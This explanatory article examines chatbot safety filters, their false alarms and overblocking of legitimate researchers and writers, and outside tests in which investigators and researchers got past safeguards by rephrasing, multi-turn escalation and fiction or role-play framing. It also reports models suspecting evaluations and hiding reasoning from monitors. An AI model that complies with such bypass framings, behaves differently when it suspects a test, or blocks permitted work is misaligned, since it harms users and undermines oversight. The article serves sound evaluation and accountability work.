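Changing the threshold trades one error for the other, but improving the filter can reduce both. An early version of Anthropic's filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons blocked about 44% of Claude's traffic, too much for a usable product. The company then wrote a much longer list of permitted content, made its training examples more varied and reset the thresholds. The new version blocked about 1.74% of traffic and also let fewer attacks through, although human testers had designed those attacks against the earlier version.

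### Different settings for different users

A filter with a single threshold applies the same standard to a toxicologist and a 14-year-old. Companies can set better thresholds if they know something about the user, because the chance of harm and the consequences of a mistake both vary from person to person.

An account's past behaviour is probably the most useful information for deciding how strict its filter should be. Suppose one exchange in 100 from a group of suspicious accounts is harmful. If a filter catches 95% of harmful exchanges and wrongly blocks 0.05% of harmless ones, 95% of the exchanges it blocks will be harmful. The company can then be much stricter with these accounts. Leong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* that Anthropic restricted suspicious accounts to older, weaker models.

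Age matters because some answers suitable for adults could harm a child. Anthropic stopped serving minors in September 2026, according to The AI Downside's *‘I’ll Simply Cancel’* (2026), a post on an anonymous blog. The blog quotes users who said they would cancel their subscriptions if Anthropic asked them to prove their identity. Estimating age from behaviour avoids identity checks, but the software will mistake some adults for children and some children for adults.

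Some experts want companies to check professions as well. In Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*, the biologist Kevin Esvelt argues that companies should restrict a broader range of biological information to approved users. A hospital virologist could then get detailed answers that the filter would withhold from unapproved users.

Credentials don't show what someone intends, though. Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* describes a grant application for work to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible. It presented the researchers as civilians, but Anthropic linked the work to a military research institute. In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude while planning experiments on bird flu. The work could have helped scientists spot dangerous strains or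 helped someone create them, and checking the researcher's profession would not have shown which. Anthropic's filters kept the researcher from using its stronger models, and the company estimated that the weaker ones gave only limited help.

### What strict filters have cost

In the most serious reported false alarm, Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who were working with information about pathogens during a hantavirus outbreak, according to The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*. The article covers the incident in one sentence and doesn't mention how many researchers were affected or whether the block delayed their work.

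pell's May 2026 post, *Claude Flags Hantavirus Vaccine Questions as Security Risk*, makes the report easier to believe. It describes asking Claude how it would develop a hantavirus vaccine. Claude Opus 4.7 gave no answer. A notice said that the model's extra safety measures sometimes pause harmless chats, and offered the option of continuing with the older Sonnet 4. A curious member of the public may tolerate the switch, but an epidemiologist may need the stronger model.

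Any one filter has to trade off preventing misuse against allowing research, but the drop from 44% to 1.74% shows that a better filter can improve the balance. The Next Web is therefore too pessimistic about filters in general when it calls this balance "structural, not solvable".

Complaints about Google's Gemini are more numerous but harder to assess. The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026) reports that an update in late August 2026 made the app block harmless fiction, role-play and a question about converting a document to Markdown, a simple text format. It also reports that the app's average rating in Google's store then fell from 4.66 to 3.86 stars. The blog relies on forum posts and another site's figures, and users may have disliked other things about the update. It also cites a tester's report that the filters blocked harmless creative work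 but missed explicit images, but that report is dated 9 August, before the update.

TechRadar's *‘I'm not risking my Gmail account’* describes similar complaints from later in the year, in a Reddit thread where Gemini users reported getting warnings for uploading a photo of themselves or editing pictures of their own children. A filter that looks for images made without consent could easily make these mistakes, because it can't tell who the user is.

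Sometimes no threshold seems good enough, and a company holds the model back. In November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models, its most advanced ones. According to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, the pause will last until Anthropic's systems for detecting and preventing misuse reach a higher standard. The six-week delay in the title is a separate decision about training the next model. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei wrote that setbacks in launching models had caused "costly delays". Neither report gives the error rates Anthropic wants to reach.

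Holding back a model has the same effect as blocking every exchange with it. In the earlier example, the filter lets through five harmful exchanges and about 999,400 harmless ones. Holding back the model would be worthwhile only if each of those five did more harm than 200,000 harmless answers did good. If the filter caught only half of the harmful exchanges, each one that got through would need to outweigh only 20,000 harmless answers. The case for holding back a model is therefore strongest when the model is dangerous and its filter is poor. Users also lose less if they can get nearly as good an answer from an older model.

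### Warnings, explanations and appeals

A false alarm does less harm when the user can do something about it. Researchers at the University of Chicago studied the published rules of 14 popular generative AI tools, including chatbots and image generators, and more than a thousand Reddit posts about how the tools applied them. Most companies listed what they prohibited but scattered the details across terms of service, help pages and FAQs. Few explained how to report a problem or appeal a decision.

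The Reddit users generally thought the tools were good at blocking obviously malicious content. They were much less happy with how the tools handled harmless creative work. Novelists complained that violence in historical and fantasy stories was blocked, and artists had trouble with ambiguous words. The same request could succeed on one attempt and fail on another, and the explanations for blocks were too general to help users fix their prompts. One user became so afraid of triggering warnings that they stopped using the tool. People with a grievance are more likely to post on Reddit, so the study is better evidence of the kinds of problems users have than of how common those problems are.

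The researchers recommend clearer rules, specific explanations, easier appeals and, where possible, warnings instead of blocks. A warning delays a harmless user by only a few seconds, so a company can show one at a much lower harm score than it would require for a block. A novelist writing a murder scene could read the warning and continue. Warnings won't work for requests for nerve agent instructions, because the person seeking them would also continue.

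Explaining a filter to users involves a similar compromise. The researchers suggest that companies publish their lists of banned terms, which would help an artist choose another word but would also help someone trying to evade the filter. Telling users that a filter has acted reveals much less. Anthropic agreed to do this for Fable 5's downgraded requests after the criticism that Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported.

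Appeals can correct individual mistakes and help the company see where its filter goes wrong. If a tenth of the users behind the 500 false alarms appealed, staff would have 50 cases to read for every million exchanges. A small service could manage that, but a very large one might not. The Chicago researchers also found that appeals could be very slow, and a correct decision two weeks later is of little use during an outbreak.

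Mistakes do much more harm when a company suspends an account than when it blocks an answer. TechRadar reports that some developers who used Google's AI tools lost access to their Gmail and stored files, and that the largely automated appeals process did not make clear what they had done wrong. Google says that the best-known suspension, in November 2026, was a mistake by its systems against account hijacking and had nothing to do with AI. According to Google, misusing Gemini disables only that service, and only after a warning, Sharma (2026) reports in *A Google account ban just went viral*. Limiting the penalty to one service makes a false alarm less damaging without letting more harmful answers through. Google is also making it easier for people to recover suspended accounts by text message.

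### Pressure to loosen filters

Critics of strict filters argue that overblocking drives people to tools with weaker safeguards, where they may be in more danger. The clearest example is the chikungunya case, which involved suspected misuse. The user reached Claude through another company's platform, which automatically sent any prompt Claude rejected to more permissive models. This shows that switching is easy, but it doesn't show that ordinary users switch when a filter blocks them.

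The evidence about ordinary users is mostly what they say they will do. Some Gemini users said on Reddit that they planned to leave or use a spare account, but their main fear was losing their email, and they could move to a chatbot with equally strict filters. To test the argument properly, researchers would need to follow people after a false alarm to see which tools they used next.

Others suspect that companies loosen their safeguards for commercial reasons. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI executives told staff that models should not refuse requests too often. Hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons, and some received step-by-step guides. The executives said they wanted to avoid blocking health researchers, so the report does not establish a commercial motive.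 The two motives are hard to separate, because researchers are also customers and may leave if they can't get answers.

Cunningham and colleagues write that the original filters' 0.38% block rate and running costs limited how widely Anthropic could use them. This gave the company reason both to loosen the filters and to build better ones.

Companies don't always loosen a filter when users ask. Android Authority's *Google asked what Gemini still gets wrong, and users didn't hold back* (2026) describes how a Google executive invited complaints and received more than 1,700 replies. Looser limits on images of celebrities were among the ten most common requests. Google promised improvements on many of the others but refused to loosen those limits.

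## Testing whether the safeguards hold

Many of the published error rates for ratings and filters come from the companies that built them. Outsiders can run their own checks by signing up as ordinary users, asking for things the chatbot shouldn't provide and counting how often it provides them. Several groups did this in 2025 and 2026. Their results range from no failures to failure every time, partly because they asked for different things in different ways.

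### How to build a sound test

Testers should use the same product as the public. Testing the model alone leaves out the filters and standing instructions around it, which may make the finished chatbot much safer. But when outside testers get a harmful answer from the finished product, they usually can't tell whether the model, the filters or the instructions failed.

Each prompt should go into a new session, because an earlier refusal or the chatbot's memory of the user could influence the next answer. Fresh sessions make results comparable, but failures that develop only over a long conversation need a separate test.

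Testers should also make harmful requests both directly and indirectly, as Ghosh and colleagues do for *AILuminate*, because a chatbot may have learned to refuse blunt wording without recognising the purpose behind it.

Two people should then judge every answer separately against a written definition of a harmful answer, ideally without knowing which chatbot wrote it. If they often disagree, the definition is probably too vague for the counts to mean much. The test should also include some harmless requests, since a chatbot that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

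Companies change their models, filters and system prompts often, so a test result applies only to the chatbot as it was during the test. Testers need to repeat the same prompts after updates to learn whether the chatbot has become safer.

The most neglected part of testing is a comparison with ordinary web search. Suppose 20 people use a chatbot to plan something dangerous and another 20 use only a search engine. If 12 people in the first group and 11 in the second produce a workable plan, the chatbot has added little, even if it answered readily. If only 2 people in the second group succeed, the chatbot has added a great deal. Researchers call this difference between the groups "uplift".

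### Six chatbots and 90 health prompts

A test of health disinformation (false health claims spread on purpose) comes closest to this design. In *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms*, Modi, Alex and colleagues (2026) sent the same 90 prompts to six chatbots over four days in November 2025. They used the public versions with default settings and started a new session for each prompt. They sought support for six false claims, including that vaccines cause autism and that alkaline diets cure cancer. They asked directly in 30 prompts and indirectly, in two styles, in the other 60.

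Two of the researchers judged the answers independently and never disagreed. They counted an answer as disinformation if it presented the false claim as fact, with no correction or disclaimer. The table shows how many answers did so.

| Chatbot (model) | Direct (of 30) | Indirect, style A (of 30) | Indirect, style B (of 30) | Total (of 90) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
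| Claude (Sonnet 4.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok (Grok 4) | 19 | 10 | 25 | 54 (60%) |
| Gemini (3.0 Pro) | 0 | 30 | 28 | 58 (64%) |
| Copilot (GPT-5) | 14 | 21 | 25 | 60 (67%) |
| Meta AI (Llama 4) | 14 | 28 | 24 | 66 (73%) |

Gemini refused every direct request but failed 58 of the 60 indirect ones. A test with only direct requests would have ranked it level with ChatGPT and Claude, even though users could get almost anything on the list by rephrasing. Grok, however, produced disinformation less often in response to indirect style A than to direct requests.

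Microsoft's Copilot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5, failed 60 times, while ChatGPT, which ran on the slightly newer GPT-5.1, never failed. The newer model may explain some of the difference, but the gap is so large that each company's filters and instructions probably matter too. That is a good reason to test products as well as models.

Modi and colleagues used prompts from a 2023 study in the *BMJ*, so they could compare responses to the direct requests over time. ChatGPT and Gemini had produced disinformation in 2023 but now produced none, and Claude produced none either time. Copilot had refused every direct request in 2023 but now complied with almost half, so a newer model evidently doesn't always make a product safer.

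The scoring was lenient in counting answers with a clear disclaimer as safe, since a person who wants to spread the text can delete the disclaimer before posting it. One of the two judges had also submitted the prompts and so presumably knew which chatbot had written each answer. All the prompts were in English, and the paper includes no replies from the companies.

### What zero failures can prove

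A score of 0 out of 90 doesn't mean that a chatbot never fails. If it fails on a share p of such prompts, and the prompts are independent of one another, the chance of seeing no failures in n prompts is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

Statisticians usually rule out a failure rate if it would produce such a clean result less than 5% of the time. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest rate that is still plausible:

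90 prompts: p = 1 − 0.05^(1/90) = 3.3%
30 prompts: p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 9.5%

When a test finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 divided by the number of prompts. ChatGPT and Claude could therefore have a true failure rate of about 3%, and Gemini could fail on nearly 10% of direct requests despite its clean score. A 3% failure rate offers little protection against a persistent user, who would have about a 53% chance of succeeding at least once in 25 independent attempts.

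Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 prompts without a failure. Two people can't easily judge that many answers for each of six chatbots, so very large tests tend to rely on grading software, which introduces its own errors.

Even the 3% figure may be too favourable, because the 90 prompts covered only six claims. If a chatbot's behaviour depended entirely on the claim, the test would amount to six trials, and a failure rate as high as 39% would be plausible. The true figure is probably much closer to 3%, since wording clearly matters too. But the calculation applies only to prompts like those in the test, not to untested disguises.

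The large differences between chatbots are still real, because a chatbot with a true failure rate of 3% would essentially never fail 58 times out of 90. Small differences, such as Grok failing on 19 direct requests and Copilot on 14, could easily be due to chance.

### GAO's covert attack plans

In *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) describes how its investigators posed as ordinary users and sought complete attack plans, rather than single answers, from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They obtained usable information from each chatbot in under 12 hours.

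GAO chose the four chatbots using survey and web traffic data and randomly assigned each of them one of two scenarios, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). Two chatbots received a scenario about a bombing meant to cause mass casualties, and two received one about an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. Investigators tested each chatbot once, ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports. GAO doesn't disclose its prompts or which chatbot produced which plan.

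All four sets of safeguards reacted. The chatbots refused requests, and the companies' systems removed text or suspended an account. The investigators got past the safeguards with widely known techniques. They then checked the chatbots' information through research, site visits and interviews with experts, including the commander of a fire department's bomb squad.

GAO judged the plans "largely viable" despite mistakes. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) mentions inaccurate maps, overlooked physical barriers and an attack date with no scheduled event. GAO assessed whether the information could help a planner, not whether an attack would succeed.

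#### The companies' objections

Anthropic objected that GAO had no baseline for measuring how much the chatbots added to what a person could find without them. IBTimes UK reports that GAO agreed a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside its scope. This is a serious gap, because speed is the main advantage GAO attributes to the chatbots. GAO acknowledges that the information wasn't new but says the chatbots turned it into plans within hours instead of weeks or months. GAO observed the hours in its test, but it had no control group to show that the same work would take weeks or months without a chatbot.

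Anthropic also objected to comparisons between chatbots that had faced different scenarios. GAO agreed that its results did not support a ranking, included too few trials for statistical significance and captured a single point in time. One success per chatbot is still enough to show that the safeguards can fail. If all four chatbots were equally hard to get past, four successes in four attempts would also make a true success rate below about 47% implausible, because a lower rate would produce that result less than about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ is about 0.05).

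OpenAI complained that GAO had not consistently separated what ChatGPT contributed from what investigators supplied or found elsewhere. The investigators did draw on outside sources and their own experience to assemble the plans, so a less skilled person might have got less. GAO referred OpenAI to its description of its methods and answered that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information that someone could use in an attack.

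All four companies said their products had improved since the spring. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists the versions tested as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash. OpenAI, which has since moved on to GPT-6, reran the prompts behind 325 of ChatGPT's responses on GPT-6 Astra and reported more refusals and safer alternatives. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) adds that the new model refused the prompts behind the three responses that OpenAI thought had fallen short of its policies.

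The replay is encouraging, but it was easier to pass than the original test because it used a fixed list of old prompts, while GAO's investigators had changed their approach whenever the chatbot refused. If the three responses were among the 325, OpenAI found fault with fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's responses in a test that still yielded usable attack information. Either OpenAI's policies allow much of what GAO considered dangerous, or a few bad answers are enough to give an attacker usable information.

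One of the companies made a similar point to GAO about more than 300 of the agency's prompts, according to Kevin Walsh, a director at GAO. It said that about a third had received benign answers, a third had been refused and a third had been redirected towards something less harmful. But the average answer matters much less than the worst one when a person can keep trying. Walsh told FedScoop that the safeguards had failed because the investigators got what they were after.

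SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, said it moderates different accounts differently and regards the paid US accounts that GAO used as lower-risk than free or foreign ones. A free account might therefore have faced stricter controls, so other testers should consider which types of account they use.

Some controls took effect too late, after the investigators already had the information. One company suspended an investigator's account after the testing had ended. Two other companies removed parts of the chat histories, though GAO couldn't tell whether this was a safety measure or an error.

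Because GAO kept its prompts secret, outsiders can't repeat the test on newer versions, though publishing the prompts would help attackers. Anthropic asked for more detail so that it could reproduce the results and strengthen its safeguards, according to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*.

### Ten chatbots and two invented teenagers

GAO's investigators worked hard to get around the safeguards, but the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaigning nonprofit, and the broadcaster CNN gave the chatbots obvious warning signs. Malay Mail's *‘Happy shooting!’* (2026) reports that CCDH and CNN posed as 13-year-old boys in the United States and Ireland on ten popular chatbots.

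The testers tried 18 scenarios, nine set in each country, including school shootings, stabbings, assassinations and bombings, according to The Indian Express' *From school maps to metal shrapnel*. Antena 3's *Investigație CNN*, a Romanian version of CNN's story, describes a sequence of four questions in which the boy first sounded troubled, then asked about past violence and finally about specific targets and weapons.

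Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* reports that eight of the ten chatbots gave help in more than half of their responses. Perplexity did so in 100% and Meta AI in 97%. Only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more than half the time. Only Claude consistently discouraged the user, doing so in 76% of responses. Character.AI, which lets people chat with invented characters, encouraged violence in seven cases.

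These percentages probably come from small samples. If CCDH scored the last two questions in each scenario, each chatbot gave 36 scored answers, and Meta AI's 97% means 35 of them. That sample is easily large enough to distinguish Meta AI from Claude, but not from Perplexity.

Many of the final questions were ordinary on their own. Hunters ask which rifle to buy, and constituents ask for a senator's office address. The earlier messages made the questions alarming, so the test measured whether a chatbot connects one message with the next. A filter that reads only the latest prompt can't make that connection, so a user can get past it without any special technique.

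The same feature makes the scoring open to dispute. Google told the news agency AFP that CCDH had tested an older model. It said its current model responded appropriately to the vast majority of the prompts and gave no "actionable" information beyond what is available in a library or on the open web. Anthropic made the same objection about publicly available information to GAO. The objection is somewhat persuasive for a street address, but less so when the person asking is apparently a distressed child, because a good answer would have tried to talk him out of it. Meta said it had taken immediate steps to fix the problem.

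CCDH's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, called the risk "entirely preventable" and cited Claude as proof. Claude's results show that the other companies could do much better. But about a quarter of its responses did not discourage the user, and the published results do not show how often Claude would wrongly treat a pupil writing an essay about a school shooting as suspicious. NDTV reports that CCDH was unsure Claude would do as well in a new test, because Anthropic had since dropped a long-standing safety pledge. The change is a reason to repeat the test, but it does not show that Claude has got worse.

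### Persistence and Cisco's 15 models

*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a study from the networking and security company Cisco, measured how much attackers gain by spreading an attack over several turns instead of using a single prompt. Cisco tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI, using about 30,000 single prompts and nearly 7,000 multi-turn attacks in more than 1,400 conversations, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*.

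Cisco reports that single prompts got past the safeguards between 2.19% and 64.91% of the time, depending on the model, and that attempts over several turns succeeded between 7.89% and 88.30% of the time.

Some increase is inevitable, because a longer conversation gives the attacker more chances. If each attempt has a 2.19% chance of success, at least one of five independent attempts would succeed about 10.5% of the time, which is more than the lowest multi-turn rate. The higher multi-turn rates therefore don't prove that a model's defences weaken as a conversation goes on.

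A better clue is that the models ranked differently in the two tests. If attackers had only gained extra chances, the models that did best against single prompts should have done best in both tests. They didn't, which suggests that some models are particularly bad at handling a request that develops gradually. A company that chooses a chatbot by its single-prompt score could therefore pick the wrong one.

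Cisco published the report in May 2026. Its range of success rates, 8% to 88%, is for multi-turn attacks in general, not specifically for questions about biological weapons, although The Next Web quoted it in a July article on that subject. The article also reports that Cisco's researchers got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. Amy Chang, who co-wrote the report, said that no model can be completely protected from a sufficiently persistent user.

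### Are safeguards getting stronger?

Unlike GAO and Cisco, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has measured change over time. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) is fairly encouraging about the effort an attack requires. The institute's experts needed about 10 minutes to find a way around one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than 7 hours for a model released six months later. But they found bypasses in every system they tested, and the improvement was uneven across models and types of request.

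Needing seven hours to get past a safeguard would deter a curious teenager, but GAO's investigators were prepared to spend up to 12. It also takes skill. Outside experts defeated one version of Anthropic's weapons filters after the company's own paid testers had failed. Stronger safeguards therefore probably do more to reduce the number of people who can get past them than to stop the most capable.

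*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the institute in December 2026, reports that the newest models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read. Models also suspect more often that they are being tested. In one of the institute's tests, a pre-release Claude model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an evaluation. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its results will look better than its behavior in ordinary use. Covert tests on consumer accounts have an advantage here because their prompts look more like those of real users.

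### When nobody is attacking

In all these tests, someone was trying to get a harmful answer. Safeguards can also fail when a person is just talking to a chatbot about their life. In August 2025, PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* reported on an earlier CCDH test. OpenAI replied that some conversations start out harmless and then move to more sensitive topics.

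Later that month, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short, common exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions wanting to die, but give an answer that goes against its safeguards many messages later.

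Long conversations would be riskier even if the safeguards never weakened. If each answer has a 0.1% chance of being harmful, a conversation with four answers has a 0.4% chance of containing a harmful one, and a conversation with 500 answers has a 39% chance. The degradation OpenAI described adds to this risk. One likely cause is that the model bases each answer on the whole conversation so far, so after hundreds of messages in which it has gone along with the user's hopelessness, it is more likely to do so again.

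Testers can easily miss these failures in short conversations. CCDH asked four questions per conversation, and Modi and colleagues asked only one. By contrast, a 16-year-old in Finland who stabbed three pupils in May 2025 had researched the attack on ChatGPT for almost four months, according to court documents obtained by CNN and described by Antena 3.

#### How many users are in distress

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published in October 2025, OpenAI first estimated that in a given week about 0.15% of users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares correspond to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. OpenAI warned that such conversations are rare and hard to detect, and that the estimates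 could change substantially as its methods improved.

OpenAI had also updated GPT-5 with help from more than 170 clinicians. On a difficult set of conversations about suicide and self-harm, an automatic grader rated 91% of the new version's answers as meeting the company's standards, up from 77%. OpenAI also reported reliability above 95% in long conversations.

These are real improvements, but OpenAI designed the test, wrote the standards and did the grading. The clinicians who reviewed answers agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. Judging a reply to a suicidal person is evidently much harder than judging whether an article claims that vaccines cause autism, a question on which two coders never disagreed. Multiplying the 9% by 1.2 million people would not reliably estimate how many got a bad answer, because OpenAI chose the test conversations for their difficulty.

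#### Newer tests

OpenAI's testing has since moved towards whole conversations, including GPT-6 Astra tests in which no single message reveals the user's intent. Outsiders are trying similar tests. The Christchurch Call Foundation, which works against violent extremism online, has tested how 11 chatbots respond to people who bring them a grievance. Jankowicz (2026) writes in *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* that the aim is to find out whether such conversations can radicalise a user.

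The most contested recent test is of ChatGPT for Teens, a version for users aged 13 to 17 that OpenAI announced in August 2026. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, reported in October that several of its protections did not work as promised. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) describes failures in alerts to parents about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders, and in support for teenagers in crisis. The chatbot also still talked like a friend when teenagers treated it as a person, but it refused explicit sexual role-play, as intended.

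Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, that the new version did not act very differently from the old one on alerts, friend-like behaviour and help with learning. Common Sense Media wants OpenAI to limit the chatbot to adults until it is safe for teenagers.

OpenAI replied that most of the testing may have happened before the parental controls were fully active, which would make the findings inaccurate. If so, the missing alerts are little evidence of how well the alerts work once they are on. The objection is less relevant to whether the chatbot talks like a friend, unless that protection was also inactive. Testers could settle such arguments by confirming that each safeguard is active before they start and recording the time of every conversation. But parents may not know about the delay either, and a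 teenager could be in crisis before the controls are active.

Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other companies whose products it reviews, but this evidently did not lead to a favourable verdict in this case.

#### The lawsuits of 2026

Several US states have sued over these complaints. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, first widened an investigation of OpenAI after a deadly shooting at Florida State University, whose suspected gunman had allegedly discussed plans for the attack with ChatGPT. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that Florida sued the company in June 2026 and that eight more attorneys general followed on 14 October.

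The eight states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They say it encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and either assisted with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits. In one, the family of a girl badly wounded in a February 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, claims that ChatGPT gave the killer "information, guidance, and assistance", Security Management reports.

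These are allegations, and people who sue are not a representative sample of users, so the cases can't show how often ChatGPT fails. But they may provide evidence the tests lack, because lawyers can demand complete chat logs and internal records. Those could show how a real conversation went wrong over weeks or months and what OpenAI's systems detected at the time. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry.

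## Acting on harmful answers that got through

After a chatbot gives someone a harmful answer, the company can try to limit what that person does with it and to stop the chatbot from giving the same answer again. Limiting the damage often fails because people can read an answer in seconds. Preventing a repeat can take months, but it depends much more on the company's effort.

### Withdrawing and deleting the answer

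The quickest step is to remove the answer from the screen, which software can do moments after a late check flags it. Suppose a chatbot tells a man with back pain to take twice the safe dose of a painkiller. Removing the answer prevents the harm if he hasn't read it yet. If he has, removal alone may make things worse, because he may remember the dose but can no longer reread the answer, show it to a pharmacist or report it. A correction would help him more, especially if it listed whom to call after taking too much.

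Withdrawing an answer works better against long instructions, such as a procedure for making a weapon, because few people could memorise them at a glance. But a user who expects the text to disappear can copy it or photograph the screen.

Deleting the whole conversation from the user's history also stops them from returning to it and asking follow-up questions. Similarly, when users request child sexual abuse material, ChatGPT stops the conversation, shows a warning and hides the chat from their history, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT can suspend accounts over CSAM requests*. OpenAI announced these measures on 16 November 2026 in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. The hidden chat may still be on the company's servers, and a company that may report the user to the authorities has good reason to keep a copy.

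Some chatbots keep notes about users from one conversation to the next, and these may need to be handled separately. If the chatbot has noted that the man takes the higher dose, deleting the conversation may not delete the note, and the mistake could reappear weeks later in an answer about a different medicine.

Companies should also tell users what they have removed. When parts of the chat histories vanished during GAO's covert test, the investigators couldn't tell whether a safety measure or a fault had caused it.

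### Warnings, pauses and bans

A warning can change what users do with an answer they have already read. It is most useful to people who believed something false and least useful to those who wanted the harmful material. Even so, OpenAI tries to reach them. Its warning about child abuse material explains the harm and lists services that help people stop.

The company can also end the conversation. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to do this when someone seems fixated on violence, and that it might pause the account after several such chats (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). Ending a conversation can't undo the help a chatbot has already given. When a reporter for Mother Jones (2026) posed as a user hinting at a mass shooting and asked about rifles that earlier attackers had used, ChatGPT gave encouragement and tactical ideas before it eventually stopped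 cooperating.

In *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*, Kumari reports that a request for child abuse material leads to a 24-hour account pause, and that repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, account closure and a police report. Business Today says OpenAI has set no standard length for pauses. Users can appeal, but they stay locked out while they wait. The measures don't yet cover voice mode, the desktop apps or the workspaces that OpenAI sells to businesses and schools.

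A ban lasts longer, but the banned person can open another account. When OpenAI bans someone, it may also close their other accounts and try to detect new ones. This doesn't always work, as the Tumbler Ridge case shows, and it can't stop the person from using another company's chatbot.

### Correcting the filter and the model

None of these steps protects the next user who asks the same question. The company can lower a filter's threshold almost at once, but this causes more false alarms. Rebuilding a filter takes longer, and Anthropic needed several weeks to rebuild Fable 5's biology filter. Retraining the chatbot usually takes longer still, though restoring an older version is faster if one is good enough.

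These repairs don't change answers the chatbot has already given. If 500 people were told the wrong painkiller dose before the company fixed the error, they will not learn of the mistake unless somebody tells them. The company could search its records for similar answers and send a correction to the users who received them, but only where it had kept the conversation and could still link it to an account.

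### What happened when researchers reported bad answers

Menz, Kuderer and colleagues (2024) tested whether chatbots would write health disinformation and what happened when someone reported it. They published the study in the medical journal *BMJ* as *Current safeguards, risk mitigation, and transparency measures of large language models*.

In September 2023 the researchers asked five chatbots for blog posts making two false claims: that sunscreen causes skin cancer and that an alkaline diet cures cancer. They sent each chatbot 20 requests per claim, for posts aimed at young adults, parents, elderly people and people with a recent cancer diagnosis. The posts had to look scientific and include testimonials from patients and doctors. The chatbots were allowed to make up journal references if needed.

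| Chatbot (model) | Posts written, September 2023 (of 40) | Behaviour 12 weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-4) | 40 | Wrote them only after a bypass |
| Bard (PaLM 2, later Gemini Pro) | 37 | Wrote them on request |
| HuggingChat (Llama 2) | 36 | Wrote them on request |
| Copilot (GPT-4) | 0 | Wrote them on request |
| Poe (Claude 2) | 0 | Refused, even with a bypass |

The first three chatbots produced 113 posts totaling more than 40,000 words. Bard wrote its 37 posts in 23 minutes. ChatGPT added a disclaimer to 37 of its 40, but put it at the end, where anyone could easily delete it. Copilot and Claude refused all the direct requests. Each also refused 80 attempts to bypass its safeguards, in which the researchers said the text was fiction or told the chatbot to play a doctor who believed the claims.

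The three chatbots that complied refused 7 of 150 requests (5%) over both rounds, and all seven refusals came in the first. The total apparently includes second-round attempts to bypass ChatGPT's safeguards, since by then ChatGPT no longer wrote the posts when asked directly.

The researchers then reported the prompts and answers through the developers' contact channels and asked them to confirm receipt. They sent a reminder after seven days and allowed four weeks in total for a reply. The developers of the three chatbots that had written the posts never confirmed receipt, but Anthropic and Poe, whose chatbot had written none, did. Every developer offered some way to report a bad answer, but Menz and colleagues found no public register of reports or of what the developers had done about them.

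The December retest sent each chatbot only five requests per claim, but the results were clear enough. Bard had moved to a newer model and still wrote the posts. ChatGPT had improved, though nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the report had contributed. Copilot had lost its safeguards altogether, so its poor results in Modi and colleagues' test two years later were not a new problem.

Someone may have read the reports without replying, but the people who sent them had no way to find out whether a fix was coming. In two of the three cases, no fix was visible after 12 weeks.

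### Reporting channels today

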